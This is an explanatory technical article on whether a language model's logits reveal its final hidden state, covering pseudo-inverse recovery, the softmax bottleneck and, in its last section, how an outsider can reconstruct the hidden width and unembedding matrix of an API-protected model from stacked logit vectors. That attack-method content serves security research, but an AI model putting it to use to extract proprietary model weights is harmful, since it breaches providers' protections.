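# Whether full-vocabulary logit vectors reveal the final hidden state of a language model

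## What are the final hidden state and the logit vector, and what would it mean for one to reveal the other?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can produce. Just before making a prediction, the network computes the final hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. Multiplying this list by a matrix gives the logit vector, a much longer list with a score for every token in the vocabulary.

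How much of the hidden state someone can work out from the logit vector matters to companies that sell access to a model through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text and get results back. These companies keep the hidden states private, but many return some of the scores in the logit vector. The question also matters to researchers who study the inside of models. They change a prompt or alter a layer, see the hidden state shift, and find that the predicted tokens look much the same. How they should interpret that result depends on how much of the hidden state those tokens could have revealed.

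### One prediction, step by step

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and the model looks up a starting vector for each one. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at every position (*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, 2026). A layer's output at one position can also depend on earlier positions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, uses the unfinished sentence "She poured the milk into the" as an example. Here, the vector at the final "the" comes to depend on "poured" and "milk". The number of coordinates in each vector, called the hidden width d, is the same at every layer.

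The last layer's output at the last position is the pre-normalization state. A normalization step rescales it to produce the final hidden state, h. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also defines the final hidden state as the vector after the final normalization and immediately before the readout. But Xu uses "final hidden state" for the vector before the normalization, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, call h the "contextualized embedding". It is worth checking which vector a paper means, because only the normalized vector is multiplied directly by the matrix that produces the logits.

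That matrix is the unembedding matrix, W (other names are softmax matrix, output head and embedding projection). It has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d coordinates of h. The logit of a token is the dot product of its row with h, so the whole logit vector is

$$\ell = Wh.$$

Some models also add a fixed bias to each score, which makes no important difference here. Once a model is trained, W is the same for every prompt, so any difference between two of the model's logit vectors comes from h.

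For a model like OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues work with d = 4,096 and V = 100,000. W then has about 410 million entries, and there are about 24 logits for each coordinate of h. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) gives dimensions of 768 and 50,257 for the older and smaller GPT-2, or about 65 logits per coordinate. Because the logits are computed from far fewer numbers, they cannot all vary independently, a limit that researchers call the softmax bottleneck.

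The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

$$p_t = \frac{\exp(\ell_t)}{\sum_s \exp(\ell_s)}.$$

A decoding rule then picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution. The model appends that token to the text and computes a new h at the new position.

A toy model, small enough to check by hand, has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. At the end of the milk sentence, its final hidden state is h = (2, 1).

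| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Centred logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.662 | −0.41 | 2 |
| glass | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.244 | −1.41 | 1 |
| bowl | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 0 |
| Tuesday | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.004 | −5.41 | −3 |

The log-probability column holds the natural logarithms of the probabilities. Each entry equals the logit minus 3.41, the logarithm of the total by which the softmax divided. Someone who has only the log-probabilities cannot determine this constant, because adding 5 to all four logits would not change the probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues describe this geometrically, saying that the softmax sends all the points on one diagonal of logit space to the same distribution.

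The last column avoids this problem by using centred logits, which are the logits minus their average over the vocabulary (1 in the toy model). Subtracting the average log-probability (−2.41) from each log-probability gives the same column, so anyone with the full list of log-probabilities can compute the centred logits. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) explains that centred logits are also mathematically convenient because the average is a linear function of the logits, so subtracting it keeps them linear in h. Log-probabilities are not linear in h because the constant subtracted from the logits to produce them is not.

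One more quantity comes up all the time, the KL divergence, which researchers use to measure how far a prediction has moved. For an old distribution p and a new one p′ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{p'_t}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It weights each token by its probability under p. In the toy model, adding 1 to the logit of "cup" gives a KL divergence of 0.098 nats, while adding 1 to the logit of "Tuesday" gives 0.003, about a thirtieth as much. Xu compares KL with logit distance, which adds up the squared changes in the centred logits and counts every token equally. The two edits are equally large by that measure. For small changes, KL is about half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes, so it depends almost entirely on how the logits of the few plausible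 tokens change relative to each other.

### Four levels of access

"The model's output" can mean several things. They differ enormously in how much they contain, and much of the confusion about hidden states and readouts comes from running them together. From least information to most:

| Level of access | What the observer holds in the toy model | How much that is when V = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
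| Chosen token | "cup" | one token |
| Top-k log-probabilities | for k = 2: cup −0.41, glass −1.41 | k numbers, for instance 20 |
| Full log-probability vector | −0.41, −1.41, −2.41, −5.41 | 100,000 numbers |
| Full logit vector | 3, 2, 1, −2 | 100,000 numbers |

An observer at one level can work out everything at the levels above it in the table, except a randomly drawn token, which also depends on the draw. Moving from the full logit vector to the full log-probability vector loses only one number, the shared constant, while moving from there to the top 20 log-probabilities loses 99,980. All the observer still knows about each missing token is that its log-probability is no higher than the lowest one shown.

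Customers of commercial models mostly have the kinds of access listed in the upper half of the table. Many APIs for frontier models expose the top 20, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026), a study from Apple by Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues found that most APIs did not return full outputs. They guessed that this was because full outputs are big and expensive to send, and that providers may also want to prevent abuse. An API that shows every logit is mainly a starting assumption in theoretical work. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), for example, develops its attacks on such an API before relaxing the assumption.

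A researcher with a downloaded model, by contrast, can print h itself and everything computed from it, so she can choose which levels of access to report. Fedzechkina and colleagues reported several side by side. They showed models a picture, asked a yes-or-no question about one object in it, and tested how well a simple classifier could predict other facts about the picture from the model's top logits and from its hidden states. The one-word answer carries a single bit, the hidden states carry the most information, and the top-k logits fall in between, carrying more as k grows.

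### Three meanings of "reveal"

To say that logits reveal the hidden state is to make one of at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The strongest sense of "reveal" is exact recovery, in which an observer who knows W and the full logit vector computes h itself. In the toy model, the row of W for "glass" is (1, 0) and the row for "bowl" is (0, 1), so the observer can read the two coordinates of h directly from their logits, 2 and 1. This kind of recovery might be possible for a model with published weights.

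When W is secret, the outputs alone can reveal the hidden state at most up to a linear map. The observer gets Ah, where A is an unknown invertible matrix that is the same for every prompt. In the toy model, someone who kept the logits for "cup" and "glass" would have the pair (3, 2). That pair is h = (2, 1) multiplied by a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), but the observer can't determine the matrix from the logits. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves a theorem of this kind for models that output probabilities, and uses it to compress the outputs. Recovery up to a linear map loses lengths, angles and the identity of each coordinate. But two different hidden states always give two different values of Ah, and if a linear classifier can read a property from h, another linear classifier can read it from Ah.

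Both of these assume exact numbers, but real ones are rounded. A more practical sense of the word is recovery accurate enough to use. If the toy model's logits were rounded to one decimal place, h = (2, 1) and h = (2.03, 1) would produce identical lists, and no method could tell them apart. An error of 0.03 is harmless if someone only wants to know roughly which state the model was in, but too large if they are trying to detect a shift of 0.02. Rounding can be a problem whether W is known or secret, so an argument that recovery works in principle doesn't show that it works on the rounded logits someone has.

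### The claim under test

Many studies of model internals report some version of the same finding, that the hidden state changed but the token readouts barely changed. A token readout here is any summary of the state in terms of tokens, such as the chosen token, a few top probabilities or the full logit vector. These studies measured quite different things.

The clearest case comes from Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. They asked vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, multiple-choice questions about an image, then altered the image and asked again. Pasting text onto the picture, such as a line naming an answer, changed the choice of a 2-billion-parameter model in 19.2% of trials, so the answer stayed the same in about four out of five. But the last-layer state changed a good deal. Its average cosine similarity to the original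 (1 means the same direction) fell to 0.866 in one condition, against 0.989 when they only shifted the image. They do not say that this average covers only the pictures whose answer stayed the same, which weakens the contrast somewhat. They measured the chosen answer and its margin over the runner-up, but did not compare full logit vectors.

Other versions use KL divergence. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, halved the size of most of the state at an early layer in ten models and measured an average change of 0.047 nats in the prediction. He argues more broadly that measures based on outputs understate what happens inside the model. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, removed 128 directions from a state halfway up Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, and the next-token distribution stayed within 0.06 nats of the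 original. Both changed states many layers before h, and the layers in between may have damped the changes before the unembedding matrix was applied. KL divergence also gives almost no weight to improbable tokens, which make up nearly all of the vocabulary, even though it covers the whole distribution.

So to be testable, the finding should be about h itself and should specify which readout did not change. The toy model shows why the choice of readout matters. When h moves from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5), the chosen token is still "cup", so an observer at the lowest level of access sees no change. At the next level, the probability of "cup" rises from 66% to 73%. In the full logit vector, two of the four scores rise by 0.5.

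The four-token example shows that "barely moved" can describe two different situations, though it proves nothing about a model with 100,000 tokens. The change in h might show up clearly in the full list of scores, even if the summary the researchers chose barely moved. Or W might pass on so little of the change that even the full list hardly moves, in which case looking at more tokens would not help much.

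## Does a full logit vector fix the hidden state when the weights are known?

In exact arithmetic, an observer who knows the unembedding matrix W and every logit can solve for the final hidden state h uniquely if W has full column rank. If the observer has log-probabilities instead of logits, W must still have full column rank after its mean row is subtracted from every row. A few models apply a more complicated function than a matrix multiplication at the output, and for those the answer depends on the function.

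### Solving for h

A full logit vector determines h if W has full column rank, which means that Wu = 0 only when u is the zero vector. Any change in h then changes at least one logit.

Suppose that two hidden states, h and h′, gave the same logit vector. Then Wh = Wh′, so W(h − h′) = 0, and full column rank forces h = h′. That proves there is only one solution. To compute it, the observer multiplies both sides of ℓ = Wh by the transpose of W:

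$$W^\top W h = W^\top \ell.$$

The matrix WᵀW is square, with d rows and d columns, and it has an inverse. To see why, suppose that WᵀWu = 0 for some u. Then uᵀWᵀWu = 0 as well, but that number is the squared length of Wu, so Wu = 0 and therefore u = 0. Multiplying by the inverse gives

$$h = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top \ell.$$

The matrix in front of ℓ is the pseudo-inverse of W, and finding it takes little compute. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of open-weight models, lists a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens and a hidden width of 2,304 for the smallest model, so the matrix to invert is only 2,304 by 2,304.

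The toy model for "She poured the milk into the" has rows (1, 0) for "glass", (0, 1) for "bowl", (1, 1) for "cup" and (−1, 0) for "Tuesday". With h = (2, 1), the logits in that order are (2, 1, 3, −2). Multiplying out WᵀW and Wᵀℓ gives two equations:

$$3h_1 + h_2 = 7, \qquad h_1 + 2h_2 = 4.$$

Their only solution is h = (2, 1).

The formula uses all V logits, but the observer needs only d of them. A matrix of rank d contains d independent rows, which form an invertible square matrix, so the logits of those d tokens are enough to compute h. In the toy model, the logits of "glass" and "bowl" are enough, and so are those of "cup" and "Tuesday". Those of "glass" and "Tuesday" are not, because both depend only on the first coordinate. The tokens' probabilities don't matter here. "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.4%, and its logit is as useful as that of "cup".

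For the smallest Gemma 2 model, 2,304 well-chosen logits out of 256,128 (less than 1% of the vocabulary) would be enough to compute h. The observer could then multiply h by W to get all the others. Finlayson and colleagues use a version of this for models with secret weights, reconstructing a full output from about d of its values. With exact numbers, the extra logits only serve as a check on the answer, but they also help average out any rounding error.

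If the hidden state h changes by a nonzero Δ, the logit vector changes by WΔ, which cannot be zero when W has full column rank. If every set of d rows of W is also independent, at most d − 1 logits can stay the same, because d unchanged logits would force h to be unchanged too. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, at least 253,825 logits would then have to change. The argument gives no minimum size for these changes, so "the readouts barely moved" could still mean that every change was tiny.

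### Do real models meet the condition?

The architecture doesn't guarantee that W has full column rank, but anyone with the weights can check. Model outputs also provide some evidence that it does. Finlayson and colleagues collected outputs from several models of known width d and computed the singular values of those outputs, which measure how much they vary along perpendicular directions. In each case the values dropped sharply at index d. A W of much lower rank would have produced an earlier drop.

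A model can easily be designed to fail the condition. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152. In each model, W was a product of two matrices, and the one applied first reduced the hidden state to D numbers, with D ranging from 32 to 4,096 across the models. When D = 32, the logits can reveal at most those 32 numbers. The hidden state can then change along at least 4,064 independent directions without affecting any logit, so seeing the logits for the full vocabulary doesn't help an observer recover the rest of it.

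Godey and Artzi's training results suggest why developers would avoid such a narrow output layer. The model with D = 4,096 reached the final loss of the D = 32 model about 16 times faster. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) attached output matrices of limited rank to pretrained models and found that performance began to suffer noticeably below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. A developer who lets the rank collapse therefore probably ends up with a worse model. This is only indirect evidence that a model uses all d directions, and for a downloaded model it makes more sense to compute the rank.

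### The softmax bottleneck

The linear map from h to the logits, which makes h recoverable, is better known as a limitation on what the model can express. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) asked in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* whether a language model could match the true next-token distribution in every context. They considered a table A of the true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. A model's logits for the same contexts form a table of the same shape. Each row of the logit table is Wh for some h, so the table has rank at most d.

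The model doesn't have to match A exactly, because the softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row. Yang and colleagues prove that such constants change the rank of the table by at most 1. It follows that if

$$d < \mathrm{rank}(A) - 1,$$

the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good the rest of the network is. This is the softmax bottleneck. Whether it matters depends on the rank of A for real language. Yang and colleagues hypothesised that this rank is high, and they conceded that it would be difficult, if possible at all, to prove. Their measurements on a trained model do show the limit on the model's side. With d = 400 and a vocabulary of 10,000, they estimated the rank of its log-probability table at 400.

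The bottleneck that limits which logits the model can produce also gives an observer far more equations than unknowns when solving for h. The limit holds as long as the output matrix has rank at most d, but recovering h requires the rank to be exactly d. If the hidden state were wider than the vocabulary, there would be no bottleneck, and the logits could not determine h.

Godey and Artzi prove that, despite this limit, a model with a hidden width of just 2 can give the most likely token the correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary. If the token rows lie at different points on a circle, pointing h at one of them gives that token the highest logit, and making h longer pushes its probability towards 1. The bottleneck restricts how the logits of all the tokens can vary together, which is hard to detect from the top token alone.

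### Log-probabilities and the lost constant

An observer with log-probabilities doesn't know the constant that separates them from the logits, but it cancels when she subtracts one log-probability from another. For tokens s and t with rows w_s and w_t,

$$\log p_s - \log p_t = (w_s - w_t)\cdot h.$$

She can therefore solve for h using differences between rows. This takes d independent differences, so she needs d + 1 tokens instead of d.

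In the toy model, the rows of W for "glass" and "Tuesday" differ by (2, 0), and their log-probabilities, −1.41 and −5.41, differ by 4, so 2h₁ = 4 and h₁ = 2. The rows for "cup" and "glass" differ by (0, 1), and their log-probabilities, −0.41 and −1.41, differ by 1, so h₂ = 1. Multiplying W by h then gives the logits, and subtracting a token's log-probability from its logit gives the constant that was lost in the softmax.

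The centred logits do the same job for all the tokens at once. Finlayson and colleagues write the operation that computes them from the probabilities as the centred log-ratio transform:

$$\mathrm{clr}(p) = \log p - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t} \log p_t.$$

On vectors that sum to zero, the softmax and this transform undo each other, so going back and forth loses nothing.

Finlayson and colleagues use the transform to prove that a model's probabilities, like its logits, lie in a d-dimensional subspace. The softmax is not linear under ordinary addition, but it is linear if adding two distributions means multiplying their probabilities token by token and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Adding two logit vectors does this to their distributions, because exponentials turn sums into products. The softmax therefore maps a subspace of logits to a subspace of distributions.

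For recovery, it matters whether this subspace really has d dimensions. The theorem gives the dimension as d, assuming that W has full rank, but there is an exception that the proof passes over. If some hidden-state direction raises all the logits by the same amount, the softmax discards it, and the probabilities have only d − 1 dimensions. Writing **1** for the vector of V ones, this happens when some u satisfies

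$$Wu = c\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad c \neq 0,$$

or in plain words, when every token's row has the same dot product with u, and that dot product isn't zero. The states h and h + u then give identical probabilities. If W has full column rank there can be only one such direction, since two different ones could be combined into a nonzero vector that W sends to zero.

When no such u exists, the log-probabilities fix h completely. If C is the matrix that subtracts the vocabulary average, the formula is

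$$h = (W^\top C W)^{-1} W^\top C \log p.$$

### A model that loses a coordinate

A second toy model shows the exception. The rows of its output matrix are (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1), so the first coordinate of h adds the same amount to every logit. The table compares h = (2, 1) with h = (7, 1).

| Row of W | Logit at (2, 1) | Logit at (7, 1) | Log-probability at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 7 | −2.44 |
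| (1, 1) | 3 | 8 | −1.44 |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 9 | −0.44 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 6 | −3.44 |

Both coordinates can be recovered from the logits, because W still has full column rank. The first logit gives h₁, and the second minus the first gives h₂. Differences between log-probabilities also give h₂, but h₁ cancels out of all of them. Moving this model from the first state to the second therefore produces a KL divergence of exactly zero over the whole vocabulary, even though the state moves by 5 units. For this model, "the full readout" is ambiguous unless it specifies logits or log-probabilities.

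The final normalization can narrow the candidates for h a little. RMSNorm, a common type, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain, so the resulting states all lie on an ellipsoid. A line crosses an ellipsoid at no more than two points, so an observer who knows the gains would be left with at most two candidates. For example, if the normalization gave every state in the toy model a length of √5, h₁ would have to be 2 or −2.

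An exact loss of this kind is unlikely in a real model. The vector of ones would have to lie in a subspace of a few thousand dimensions in a space of perhaps 250,000, which has probability zero for a random W. But trained matrices aren't random, and training seems to produce large shifts shared by all tokens. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) describes training runs on a model in the style of Gemma 3 1B. When the output matrix was trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, the logits grew much larger, mainly in the part shared by all tokens.

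A large shift shared by every row of W doesn't by itself make a direction of h unrecoverable. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, note that adding the same vector v to every row changes all the logits by v·h and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also leaves the differences between rows unchanged, and recovery from log-probabilities uses only those differences. The observer loses a direction only if the rows do not differ along it at all. If they differ very slightly, she can still recover h in exact arithmetic, but rounding may make the result inaccurate.

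### Output layers with something extra

If the output layer adds a fixed bias β to the logits, an observer who knows the weights also knows β. She can subtract it from the logits, or from the log-probabilities before centring them, and then recover the hidden state as she would without the bias, under the same conditions on W.

Logit soft-capping bends the scores. In Gemma 2, the model computes a raw logit z = w·h for each token and then replaces it with

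$$\ell = 30\tanh(z/30),$$

which keeps every final logit between −30 and 30. Google DeepMind also use a cap of 50 inside the attention layers, but that has no bearing on reading h from the output. Small logits hardly change under the final cap, while large ones shrink a lot. A raw logit of 10 becomes 9.6, 30 becomes 22.8 and 90 becomes 29.9. The curve always rises, so no two raw logits give the same capped one. An observer with the full capped logits can undo the cap one token at a time, using z = 30 artanh(ℓ/30), and then apply the pseudo-inverse. Inversion survives here too, although the curve is so flat near 30 that a small rounding error in ℓ can become a large error in z.

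Log-probabilities from a capped model are harder to invert. They equal the capped logits minus an unknown constant, which the observer has to find before undoing the cap. She can try different constants, undo the cap for each, and check whether W could have produced the result. With V equations and only d + 1 unknowns, there will normally be a single solution, but counting equations doesn't prove this for every W.

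The cap can even make a lost coordinate recoverable. In the second toy model, the last two tokens' log-probabilities differ by 3 at both (2, 1) and (7, 1). With Gemma 2's cap added, they differ by 2.98 at (2, 1) and 2.82 at (7, 1), because the cap compresses larger logits more. The probabilities therefore depend on the first coordinate, which they did not without the cap.

Gemma 2's final logit cap makes the readout nonlinear enough to matter in practice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tests how well a linear approximation describes the readout with and without the cap. Gemma 2 differed from the other models in the study, and the cap accounted for most of that difference.

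Later Gemma models differ in whether they cap the final logits. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says "we replace the soft-capping of Gemma 2 with QK-norm", but QK-norm is applied inside the attention layers, so this doesn't establish whether the final logits are still capped. The Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page lists the final cap as "None" for the 4-billion-parameter model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the normalization layers without mentioning a final cap, but a published configuration for a Gemma 4 model sets one at 30. Anyone trying to invert a model's logits should therefore check that exact model's configuration.

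A mixture of softmaxes is a much bigger departure. Yang and colleagues proposed it as a way around the bottleneck. The network turns its last internal state g into several vectors h₁, …, h_K, applies W and the softmax to each one, and averages the resulting distributions with weights π_k that also depend on g:

$$p = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k).$$

Because the averaging comes after the softmax, the log-probabilities no longer have to lie in a d-dimensional subspace. On the same 10,000-word vocabulary, a model with 15 softmaxes and a width of 280 produced a log-probability table with an estimated rank of 9,981. When Yang and colleagues averaged the vectors before the softmax instead, the rank was 280, as it would be for an ordinary model.

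The pseudo-inverse fails for a mixture of softmaxes because the log-probabilities are no longer linear in a single h. An observer could still search numerically for a state that matches the probabilities. Counting unknowns doesn't rule out recovery, since fifteen vectors of width 280 and their weights have 4,214 free numbers, against 9,999 free probabilities. Godey and Artzi also point out that for any output layer, the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state has rank at most d. So the outputs have high rank because they lie on a curved surface, which has no more dimensions than the hidden state.

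A model may instead average several softmaxes, each computed from its own vector. Full column rank of W then no longer guarantees that the hidden state can be recovered, although inversion may still work for a particular model. For example, suppose the hidden state g is a single number, the two vectors are h₁ = tanh(g) and h₂ = tanh(−g), and both mixture weights are one half. Changing g to −g swaps the two softmaxes and leaves their average the same, so an observer who knew W and every probability could not tell the two states apart, even if W met all the conditions above.

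This problem is rare. Godey and Artzi say that current language-model architectures share the same kind of output layer, a single matrix followed by a softmax. Mixture-of-experts models have it too, because they combine the outputs of several subnetworks inside their layers, before the unembedding. The observer can therefore still solve for h in the usual way.

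## What can be recovered when the weights are secret?

An observer who doesn't know the unembedding matrix W can use full logit vectors from a few thousand prompts to find the hidden width d and reconstruct W up to an unknown invertible matrix. She can then recover the final hidden state h from each new logit vector, up to an unknown linear map. She can never determine that map completely from logits, because networks with different weights can give the same logits for every prompt. Almost all models normalize their last state, which could in principle let her narrow the map to little more than a rotation, but the known methods would take far too long for a large model.

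### Factoring a stack of logit vectors

Suppose the observer sends n prompts, with n larger than d, and puts the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is W times the hidden state for that prompt, so if H is the matrix whose columns are those hidden states,

$$Q = WH.$$

Because of the softmax bottleneck, the rank of Q can't exceed d, even if Q has 100,000 rows and 5,000 columns. In Lemma 4.1, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* states this bound and adds that the rank equals d if W and H both have rank d. This means that W must have full column rank, which recovery with known weights also requires, and that the hidden states in H must span all d dimensions. If a model's hidden states had 4,096 coordinates but all lay in the same 3,000-dimensional subspace, the observer would find a rank of 3,000.

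The singular value decomposition gives her the rank and a version of W at the same time. With the zero singular values left out, it writes Q as

$$Q = U\Sigma R^\top,$$

where Σ is a diagonal matrix holding the d singular values, and U and R each have d perpendicular columns of length 1. Multiplying both sides by R on the right leaves UΣ on one side and WHR on the other. HR is a square matrix with d rows and d columns. Calling it G,

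$$\tilde W = U\Sigma = WG.$$

This is the first half of the paper's Lemma 4.2. The observer can compute W̃ without knowing W or G, but she knows that G has an inverse, since otherwise W̃ would have rank below d.

She can now treat W̃ as if it were the real unembedding matrix. A new logit vector is ℓ = Wh = W̃G⁻¹h, so applying the pseudo-inverse of W̃ gives

$$(\tilde W^\top \tilde W)^{-1}\tilde W^\top \ell = G^{-1}h.$$

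The unknown matrix G is the same for every prompt as long as she keeps the same W̃. If she has log-probabilities instead of logits, she can centre each column first and then follow the same steps. This fails only in the rare model where the softmax discards a direction of h.

Someone with exact logits could even skip the decomposition. Finlayson and colleagues point out that any d linearly independent outputs form a basis for the model's image, the subspace that contains all its logit vectors. Every new output can therefore be written as a linear combination of those d outputs.

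In the toy model with d = 2, the logits for "cup", "glass", "bowl" and "Tuesday" are (3, 2, 1, −2) after the milk sentence. Suppose a second prompt gives (4, 1, 3, −1) and a third gives (13, 7, 6, −7). The third list is three times the first plus the second, so the observer gives the three prompts the coordinates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). The true hidden states are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (7, 6), which have the same relationship. She has therefore recovered how the states are related, but not their values. She cannot determine G, which here is the matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 3).

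### Tests on open models

Real logits contain rounding errors, which add many tiny singular values where exact arithmetic would give zeros. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* deals with this by sorting the singular values and looking for the largest ratio between consecutive ones. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, each new prompt adds another sizeable singular value until there are 2,048 of them, after which the count stops growing. The logits of slightly more than d tokens, rather than the whole vocabulary, are normally enough to find the width d.

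The paper tests the method on six models with published weights, so the results can be checked against the real values. The error in the recovered weights is the root-mean-square difference that remains after applying the matrix that best maps W̃ onto the real W. For comparison, the paper reports a difference of 2 × 10⁻² between the real weights and those of a randomly initialized model. The last column below shows that baseline divided by each error.

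| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W | Baseline ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 667 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 250 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 400 |

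The recovered width is within one of the true value for every model except GPT-2 Small, which has about a dozen directions too weak for the method to detect. The paper describes the random baseline as 100 to 500 times higher than its errors, but the ratio is only 33 and 50 for the two GPT-2 models in its own figures. The errors for those two models are still small.

The fitted matrix has millions of free entries, but they can't explain much of the gap between the observed error and the baseline. LLaMA 7B's W has 32,000 rows, one for each vocabulary token, and 4,096 columns. If W̃ were random, the best fit would account for only about 13% of the squared size of W, which would lower the error by about 7%. The observed error is 250 times smaller than the baseline. However, the fit uses the true W, so an outsider could not carry out this step.

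The logits can also reveal which normalization the model uses. LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling, which removes one dimension. A fixed bias added afterwards usually brings the rank back to d. If the observer subtracts one prompt's logits from all the others, the bias cancels and the rank drops to d − 1, whereas with RMSNorm it stays at d. The paper's test distinguished the two correctly on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, although it needed adjustments for models running below 32-bit precision.

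### Why the outputs cannot fix G

By the second half of Lemma 4.2, nobody can extract W exactly from a transformer's logits. The proof constructs a second network that has a different W but gives the same output for every prompt.

For the toy model, doubling the first coordinate of every hidden state and halving the first column of W is enough. The state after the milk sentence becomes (4, 1) and the row for "cup" becomes (0.5, 1), so its logit is still 3. The other logits don't change either. More generally, if S is any invertible matrix, a network with hidden state Sh and unembedding matrix WS⁻¹ has the logits

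$$(WS^{-1})(Sh) = Wh.$$

A real transformer could produce Sh. Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds something to it, so changing the last layer alone isn't enough. Instead, we multiply everything that goes into the vector, including the starting vector for each token, by S, and multiply every matrix that reads the vector by S⁻¹. Each layer then computes exactly what it did before.

Normalization rules out most choices of S. A normalization layer divides a vector by its size. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes the sizes of different vectors by different factors, and no fixed matrix later in the network can undo that. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, which leaves their sizes unchanged, so applying it before normalization gives the same result as applying it after. The paper shows that the construction still works for orthogonal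 matrices with RMSNorm. It also works with LayerNorm if the matrix maps the vector of all ones to itself or its negative.

A rotation therefore always remains undetectable, even with more prompts. At a width of 4,096, an unknown rotation leaves 8.4 million free parameters, about half the 16.8 million left by an arbitrary invertible matrix.

### What the ellipse adds

The same normalization that rules out most compensating changes also leaves a pattern in the logits. Take a model with RMSNorm and no bias, and let u be the pre-normalization state rescaled to length 1. Every u lies on a sphere. The model multiplies each coordinate of u by a fixed amount to get h, and the observer's coordinates are G⁻¹h, so she sees

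$$y = Bu$$

for some fixed, unknown matrix B. Multiplying a sphere by a matrix stretches it into an ellipsoid.

In two dimensions, the observer's points would lie on an ellipse. With enough points, she could measure the ellipse's long and short axes and undo the stretching by squashing it back into a circle. But a circle looks the same however it is turned, so she could not tell from the points how it was originally oriented.

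The algebra is the same for any d. The points y lie on the ellipsoid yᵀEy = 1, where E is the inverse of BBᵀ. Once she has estimated E, she finds any matrix F for which FFᵀ = BBᵀ. Then F⁻¹y = Ou, where O is an unknown orthogonal matrix. If the normalization adds a bias, the ellipsoid is not centred at the origin, and she must estimate its centre too.

She recovers u up to a rotation, rather than h, because the gains come between the two. A model with different gains could produce identical outputs if the columns of W were rescaled to compensate. The angles she finds are therefore those between pre-normalization states, and the angles between final hidden states remain uncertain unless the gains are all equal.

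This extra step requires solving for the d(d + 3)/2 unknown entries in E and the centre, which is 8,394,752 entries for a width of 4,096. Each output supplies one equation, so the step needs millions of outputs, whereas finding W̃ takes only about 4,096. The time to solve the equations grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling the width makes solving them take 64 times as long. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* demonstrates the method on Pythia-14M, a very small model, but gives an efficient algorithm only for recovery up to an invertible matrix.

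*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) improved the fitting method and measured how badly it scales. Real normalization layers add a small constant before dividing, which leaves the points slightly inside the ellipsoid. With small models, the earlier method sometimes fitted a surface that wasn't an ellipsoid. The paper instead used an algorithm that can only return ellipsoids and tested it on a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. The algorithm closely recovered the ellipsoid's shape, orientation and centre, but slightly underestimated the stretching.

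They then timed fits in 8 to 256 dimensions on 64 processors and extrapolated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. They warn that this estimate is only meant to give an intuition, and it can hardly do more when it is extrapolated from 256 dimensions to about 8,000. They also leave open whether someone could find a much faster method.

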